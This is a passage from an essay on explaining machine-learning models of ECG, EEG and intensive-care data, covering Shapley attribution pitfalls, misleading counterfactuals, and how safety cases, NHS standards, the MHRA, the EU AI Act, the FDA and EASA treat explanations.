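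Like a conduction fault in this example, an eye channel is associated with the target only when the analyst takes another feature into account. *cc-Shapley* attributes the eye channel's apparent importance to collider bias, which arises when an analyst holds fixed something that two independent causes both affect. Among moments when channel 1 reads 3, a larger eye signal must mean a smaller brain signal, so the eye channel becomes informative even though the two signals are unrelated. To tell this bias from a real interaction, a researcher needs to know something about how the data arose, for instance that eye movements reach the first electrode as noise.

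Haufe and colleagues have shown that faithfulness isn't enough for discovery, but their proposed criterion works better as a warning than as a rule. A feature that has no association of its own with the outcome needs a closer look before it is called a sign of disease or discarded. Researchers are still developing better methods, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), for example, extends this work beyond linear models.

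### Six limb leads, two independent voltages

ECG leads raise a different problem, because several of them contain exactly the same information. Four of the six limb leads follow from leads I and II:

III = II − I

aVR = −(I + II) / 2

aVL = I − II / 2

aVF = II − I / 2

Suppose one model outputs the voltage in lead III and another outputs lead II minus lead I. They give the same output for every ECG that a correctly connected machine can record. In one patient, leads I, II and III read 0.6, 1.2 and 0.6 millivolts. If the voltages are normally distributed across patients, with an average of zero and the same variance in each lead, the Shapley scores are:

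| Model and type of score | Lead I | Lead II | Lead III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads lead III, interventional | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Model that subtracts I from II, interventional | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Either model, observational | −0.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The interventional scores are what Chen and colleagues call "true to the model". They show which leads each model uses, which is what an auditor needs to know. However, the software calculates them by combining leads from different patients, which gives the model ECGs that no human body could produce. The two models' outputs differ only on these impossible ECGs.

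The observational scores are true to the data. They depend only on the models' outputs for possible ECGs, so they are the same for both models. A researcher who wants to know where the information in an ECG lies would prefer them, because the heart works the same way whichever of the two formulas a model learned.

Chen and colleagues found that training a different model can also produce this effect. In their gene experiment, they used an Elastic Net, which unlike the Lasso also penalises squared weights. The model spread its reliance over correlated genes, and ordinary interventional scores then recovered more of the true genes. For the three leads, the penalty on squared weights alone would favour weights of −1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 over 0, 0 and 1, although both sets give identical outputs. Training the Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the observational scores took six hours.

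An explanation can be true to the data and still misdescribe the body. The observational scores, for example, gave some importance even to the eye channel. Equal importance for leads II and III isn't a fact about the heart either, because the limb leads are different views of one electrical process, which at any moment has a strength and a direction in the plane of the chest. Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting a model's inputs as independent underlying factors, so that the two kinds of score agree. For limb leads, strength and direction would be sensible factors to start with. A leftward turn of the heart's electrical direction, one of the changes that raised the predicted risk of sudden death, is already described in these terms.

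### When all good models agree

Overlapping inputs allow equally accurate models to rely on different features. Arends and colleagues gave their networks only leads I and II and the six chest leads, none of which can be calculated exactly from the others. Explanation maps from separate training runs still agreed only moderately, possibly because neighbouring chest leads overlap, as do neighbouring parts of a wave. Arends and colleagues would treat such maps as exploratory at most.

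Training many models and keeping only what they share removes some accidents of individual models. It would not remove the eye channel, since every model that predicts the brain signal perfectly must subtract it. In Haufe and colleagues' 64-channel simulation, the classifiers gave large weights to a corner of the grid that contained no signal. These weights were highly stable across the 100 datasets and would have passed a test of statistical significance. Lead III could be dropped even though it carries real information about the heart, because leads I and II make it redundant. Agreement between models therefore shows what is useful for prediction, which can include channels without the signal of interest and leave out channels that carry it.

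Choosing a simpler model doesn't help either, since the model of the brain signal already has only two weights, which anyone can read. Haufe and colleagues use such cases to argue that we can't interpret even "interpretable" models without knowing how their training data arose.

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) argues that researchers can still learn about the world from a neural network, even though its individual parts don't represent anything in the world. In a traditional scientific model, each part stands for something real, a property the paper calls elementwise representationality. For example, one number in a model of a drug may be the rate at which the kidneys remove it, so a scientist can learn about the kidneys by reading that number. To learn from a neural network, researchers instead need "property descriptors" designed for scientific inference.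 The activation pattern seems to be a good example, because it combines all the weights with the data to estimate a fact about the brain, rather than reading one from a single weight.

### An edited ECG is not a treated patient

A feature that is strongly associated with a disease need not cause it. This is especially easy to forget with counterfactuals, because they are phrased as changes. "If the T waves were lower, the network would no longer predict high potassium" may be true of the network, but the potassium causes the tall T waves, and lowering the waves wouldn't lower the potassium. For example, the calcium that doctors inject in an emergency protects the heart and can quickly make the ECG look more normal, but the potassium in the blood stays high until other treatment removes it.

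Intensive-care records contain treatments as well as measurements, which makes it more tempting to read an explanation of the model as treatment advice. A network that predicts death may give a lower risk if an analyst deletes a blood-pressure-raising drug from the record, because doctors give this drug to the sickest patients, but stopping the drug could kill the patient. Haufe and colleagues warn against using counterfactuals as treatment advice for this reason. They cite a result that finding the right intervention generally requires complete knowledge of the causes at work, which observational data can't provide.

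The eye channel shows that a counterfactual can also describe an event that would never happen. The smallest change that brings the model's output from 1 to 0 lowers channel 1 from 3 to 2.5 and raises channel 2 from 2 to 2.5. If the brain signal disappeared and the eye movement stayed the same, both channels would read 2. The counterfactual therefore implies that the person moved their eyes more, which has nothing to do with the brain signal.

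Arends and colleagues rank explanations of ECG networks on a scale from 0 (a bare prediction) to 5 (an expert's account). A heatmap is at level 1 and a counterfactual at level 2 or 3. They call level 4 "causal reasoning", but their example is an ST segment change that suggests a heart attack, which is an inference from effect to cause. Only the level 5 example predicts how the disease will develop without treatment. Supporting such a claim requires evidence from outside the network, such as a trial or an experiment on heart tissue.

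### The faithfulness that discovery requires

An unfaithful explanation can still suggest a good hypothesis, as Chen and colleagues' gene experiment showed, but a hypothesis is only worth testing if it is more likely to be true than a guess. In that experiment, 40 of the 1,000 genes affected the simulated drug response, so a researcher who picked genes at random would test 25 for each success. An explanation that raised the success rate to one in five would reduce that to five tests, even though most of its suggestions would be wrong. An explanation unrelated to anything that good models have learned offers no such advantage. If it looks convincing, it may do worse than guessing, because experts tend to recognise what they already know. Wilming and colleagues worry that a pathologist who sees a heatmap will look for familiar patterns and ignore the unfamiliar ones, where a discovery would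 be.

Discovery therefore needs explanations that are faithful to what many good models have in common. A researcher can check this with little effort by retraining the model from new random starts, and ideally also with a different architecture and on data from another hospital.

Once software can measure the feature without the network, the researcher should next check whether the feature alone is associated with the disease in the data. If it isn't, the feature may be informative only in combination with others, or it may only help remove noise. The researcher should find out which before going further.

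Independent confirmation also needs care, because the usual statistical analysis can repeat the model's mistake. Medical researchers normally test a new marker in a regression that adjusts for other measurements. In new recordings with the two EEG channels, this regression would again give the eye channel a weight of −1, and more data would only make the result look more certain. Researchers should therefore report the simple association as well as the adjusted one. The slope in the sudden-death research shows an association in both analyses.

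Some mistakes would remain even after this. If people move their eyes more during the task that produces the brain signal, the eye channel will be associated with the task in every new group of volunteers, with or without adjustment. More EEGs of the same kind can't correct the error, so the researcher would have to ask people to keep their eyes still, or record the brain in a way that eye movements don't affect.

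## What safety cases and regulators ask of explanations

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It splits one broad claim into narrower ones until each can be tested. A reviewer who isn't convinced can point to the claim that lacks support.

For ordinary software, many of the narrow claims come from a specification. An infusion pump must stop when there is air in the line, and a tester can put air in the line to check that it does. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, point out that machine learning often has no such specification. Their example is a system that advises doctors when to wean a patient from a mechanical ventilator. A patient who comes off too early may need the breathing tube again, and one who stays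 on too long risks infection. Doctors can't write down an exact rule for when a patient is ready, so the system has to learn this from data.

Jia and colleagues build a safety argument for this system and examine where explanations can serve as evidence. They conclude that explanations are valuable but can't establish safety by themselves.

### Which claims an explanation can support

A simplified argument for a weaning adviser shows why other evidence is necessary.

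| Claim | What an explanation can contribute | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on the patient's condition, not on the ward's habits | Importance scores averaged over many patients | A test that the scores are faithful; reruns with doctors' orders hidden |
| A small measurement error doesn't reverse the advice | Counterfactuals that show the smallest change that would reverse it | Tests with realistic errors on many patients |
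| Dangerous advice is rare | Hints about which patients to test | Results for enough new patients |
| Doctors notice wrong advice | A local explanation beside each recommendation | An experiment that includes wrong advice and a group without explanations |
| Investigators can find the cause of an incident | An explanation of the prediction in question | The stored data and the exact version of the model |

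Counterfactuals are unusually good evidence here because they can be checked directly. Suppose the model recommends weaning, but would recommend waiting if the patient's oxygen saturation were one percentage point lower. If the sensor is often wrong by two points, sensor error alone could change the advice for this patient. An engineer can confirm this by entering the lower value and rerunning the model, without trusting the method that found the counterfactual. But when a search finds no small change that reverses the recommendation, it may simply have missed one.

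Importance scores are harder to use. A chart that ranks breathing rate and alertness at the top supports the first claim only if the chart is faithful to the model. A good safety case would include that faithfulness as a further claim and back it with tests on the same model.

The third claim is about a rate, so the hospital has to count dangerous recommendations in enough new patients to estimate it, however many convincing charts it has.

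Most of this argument is about auditing, because its reader is deciding whether to allow the system, though the fourth claim is about user support. The format doesn't require any particular test of faithfulness, but it gives a reviewer a place to ask for one.

### Explanations in NHS safety files

England's National Health Service already requires safety cases for health software. Two standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use the software, also require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and how each risk is controlled. Both standards were written for predictable software and do not specify how to document a trained model's reasoning.

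Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes adding explanations to these existing documents at five points:

1. When developers look for hazards, a global explanation shows which inputs the model relies on. Suspicious ones go into the hazard log.
2. During validation, local explanations show whether individual predictions fit the expected clinical reasoning.
3. During clinical evaluation, clinicians try out the explanations, and the team records any confusion as a new risk.
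4. Before release, the safety case brings the findings together and links each to a hazard and its remedy.
5. After release, the team repeats the explanations to see whether the model's reliance on its inputs is changing.

The proposal comes from one independent researcher, a registered nurse, and is not NHS policy. Gigiu illustrates it with a simulated sepsis warning system. Averaged SHAP scores show that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and gives little weight to lactate and breathing rate. The team logs a hazard that the model might miss patients with unusual symptoms, then adds data and retrains it. Afterwards, the scores look more balanced and LIME explanations fit what doctors would expect.

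The example shows how the paperwork would work and how an explanation can mislead a safety team. Because a lactate test often reflects a doctor's existing suspicion, a model that gives lactate little weight might be the better early warning, and the weight on age may be a legitimate correction. More balanced scores after retraining also don't show that the model misses fewer patients. Missed cases are the hazard, and the team could count them directly before and after retraining, with unusual presentations counted separately.

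The fifth checkpoint needs a baseline. Arends and colleagues found only moderate agreement between maps from ECG networks trained on the same data, so explanations may shift after a routine update even if nothing has gone wrong. A hospital would first have to retrain the model several times on unchanged data to learn how much the scores normally vary. A new mix of patients can also change the average scores, even if the model stays the same.

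Gigiu rightly treats explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive" and calls for them to be used alongside tests of performance and bias. The framework serves audits and, through the third of its five checkpoints, user support. Gigiu mentions faithfulness as a concern, but none of the checkpoints tests it, and the second mainly checks plausibility. A team could therefore complete every step with explanations that misdescribe the model.

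### A rehearsal with the UK regulator

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, runs a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock. In the sandbox, the agency works through real products with their developers to find where existing rules fall short. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 with four case studies, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025).

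The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes an online workshop on explanations, held on 18 March 2025 as part of the pilot. The participants came from the MHRA, the NHS, industry, universities and NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments. They worked with OncoFlow, a tool that suggests cancer treatments. One of its models extracts facts from a patient's records, and a second matches them to guidelines, trials and other sources.

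The participants considered three kinds of explanation. A written statement describes in general terms how the tool reaches its suggestions. A display of "model reasoning" shows the steps from the patient's data to a specific recommendation. A quantitative explanation scores the inputs, for example with a SHAP chart of the words in a clinical report that most affect what the tool extracts.

They wanted a standard template for the written statements, possibly endorsed by the regulator. For the reasoning display, they wanted a short summary with further detail on request and a clear notice when a source was missing. The notice is sensible because a recommendation based on an incomplete record can look as well reasoned as any other. Some pointed out that the record may also omit a patient's preferences and social circumstances, which doctors would normally discuss.

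Participants were more sceptical of the quantitative methods. They worried that statistically important factors might not match clinical reasoning, and noted that SHAP and LIME themselves need explaining. They also suggested comparing several methods, since agreement might be a sign of reliability, and checking the results against clinicians' experience. The ECG experiments give reasons to distrust both checks. Two methods can agree because they calculate nearly the same quantity, and clinicians' experience tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it reflects how the model works.

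The workshop collected opinions and took no measurements. OncoFlow processes documents instead of signals, so a clinician can compare an extracted fact with the sentence it came from, which isn't possible with a highlighted T wave. The findings about layout and missing information probably apply to ECG and intensive-care systems, but those about reasoning steps may not.

The workshop participants agreed that different readers need different explanations. They thought global explanations were more useful to regulators and local ones to clinicians, which largely matches the division between audits and user support. The workshop report also cites a British and American standard, BS/AAMI 34971:2023, which defines explainability as presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand. The definition assumes that the factors shown did influence the decision. For an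 opaque system that can't be fully explained, the standard calls for a justification and other safeguards.

The MHRA stresses that the workshop report is not formal policy. The agency has passed the pilot's findings to a national commission, which is advising it on a new framework for AI in healthcare. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) gave 2026 as the framework's publication date. A second phase of the Airlock, with seven candidates, ended in March 2026, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*.

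### Three duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is binding law that places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Three of its articles concern explanations, each for a different reader.

Article 13 requires manufacturers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Most of this serves user support, although a hospital could also use the accuracy figures when deciding whether to buy the system.

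Article 14 requires that the people who supervise the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or override it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. An explanation is one possible way to meet these requirements, but the experiments with clinicians suggest that it is a weak one unless the manufacturer has shown that people reject more wrong advice with it than without it.

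Neither article sets a faithfulness test for explanations. An assessor could still object to a misleading heatmap under Article 14, because it would prevent supervisors from interpreting the output correctly. Much will depend on what evidence assessors accept.

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation that made the decision must explain its main elements and the AI system's role in it. For example, a hospital might explain that the software rated a patient as low priority, a nurse agreed after checking two measurements, and the patient therefore waited. This account describes what people and software did together, and it could be accurate even if nobody knew why the software gave its rating. If the hospital adds that the rating was low because of a normal heart rate, it is making a claim about the model that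 should also be true.

The right covers only uses on a particular list in the Act. The list includes emergency patient triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A patient may therefore not have this right if a network misreads their ECG, though other laws might provide one.

### Why an ECG network can't explain its way out of regulation

In the United States, a law passed in 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exemption in non-binding guidance. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that a revision of 6 January 2026 replaced the version from 2022. The agency issued a corrected text on 29 January, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software is exempt only if it meets all four conditions:

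1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal or a pattern of repeated measurements.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

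The first condition decides the matter for nearly every model that reads medical time series. The FDA counts an ECG waveform, and even a QRS complex, as a pattern. Its examples show how few measurements are enough:

| What the software analyses | Result under the guidance |
|---|---|
| An ECG waveform, to detect an irregular rhythm | Medical device |
| Five successive intervals between heartbeats, to suggest further tests | Medical device |
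| Hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings, to warn of deterioration | Medical device |
| Several blood tests for heart damage over 24 hours, to estimate the size of a heart attack | Medical device |
| Daily blood chemistry results, to suggest options for intravenous fluids | Can be exempt |
| A doctor's written diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, to list treatment options | Can be exempt |

The FDA acknowledges that the boundary is a continuum from a single sample to continuous sampling. But an ECG network is clearly on the device side, and even a perfect explanation would not exempt it. The guidance doesn't specify what evidence the manufacturer of such a device must provide, so an ECG company can't tell from it whether its explanations have to be faithful.

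The guidance deals with explanations under the fourth condition. The FDA recommends that developers name the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, and report on the patients in their data and the results of clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected values for each patient. The aim is to let clinicians judge the recommendation and whether the software suits their patients.

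In one example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published a summary of its performance. The software still fails the fourth condition because doctors can't tell which information it takes from the record, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which key variables influenced a recommendation.

Software for urgent decisions also fails the fourth condition, because the FDA considers the clinician unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. A tool that estimates the future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be exempt from device regulation, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Sepsis alarms are also devices, as is software that looks for heart attacks using ST-segment changes copied from written ECG reports, even though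 it doesn't analyze the waveform itself.

This is a sound reason not to rely on explanations in an emergency, but having enough time doesn't guarantee a useful review. Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians who were not treating emergencies, and heatmaps still did not clearly help them.

The fourth condition serves user support, and it requires the developer to disclose data and test results as well as an explanation. But the guidance does not call for testing whether the "key variables" shown are the ones the model used. It mentions that some developers may need usability testing, which can show whether clinicians understand a list of variables, but a false list can also be easy to understand. The misleading rules that Lakkaraju and Bastani showed to law students would probably have done well in such a test.

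The exemption also gives developers an incentive to make their software's reasoning look easy to review, because doing so is partly how they can avoid device regulation. The FDA does not examine exempt software as a device before it goes on sale, so the explanations that matter most to a product's legal status may be ones no regulator has tested.

### Pilots and accident investigators

Aviation is a useful comparison because its regulators have long dealt with both operators under time pressure and investigators with months to study one event. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats their needs separately in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. It places explanations for development and post-operational analysis under AI assurance, along with methods for checking how a model learned. It places explanations for use during operations under human factors,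 along with human-AI teamwork and error management.

The first kind is for developers and investigators, and the second is for people such as pilots. In medicine, these roughly correspond to auditing and user support. Different specialists also take charge of each kind. Engineers can test whether an explanation describes the model, while human-factors experts can test whether a busy operator understands it and acts well. A medical developer who uses one heatmap for both purposes may not test it properly for either.

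Investigators need a local explanation because they are studying one event, but they use it to audit the system, so the usual division of medical explanations doesn't quite cover them. Unlike a pilot or a nurse, they also have time to run experiments on the model.

EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. The paper covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more independent systems for later. In November 2025, EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposed framework classifies systems by how much authority they have, adjusts requirements to each system's effect on safety, and includes explainability among its key elements. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect this general framework to the existing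 rules for each part of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

An intensive-care unit could use the same division. A nurse at the bedside needs little more than the patient's current risk, its recent trend and a warning if a sensor has come loose. But suppose the respiratory alarm of Hüser and colleagues doesn't sound before a patient's lungs fail. An investigator then needs the data available at each moment, the model version and the alarm threshold. If the hospital has saved only a chart of important variables, the investigator can't test whether the chart was right. With the data and the model, the investigator can restore a missing value, rerun the prediction and see whether the alarm would have sounded.

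The stored record should cover the whole system, not just the model. Each alarm silences new ones for four hours. If the model detected the danger in that period, even a perfect explanation of its prediction would not show why nobody heard a new alarm.
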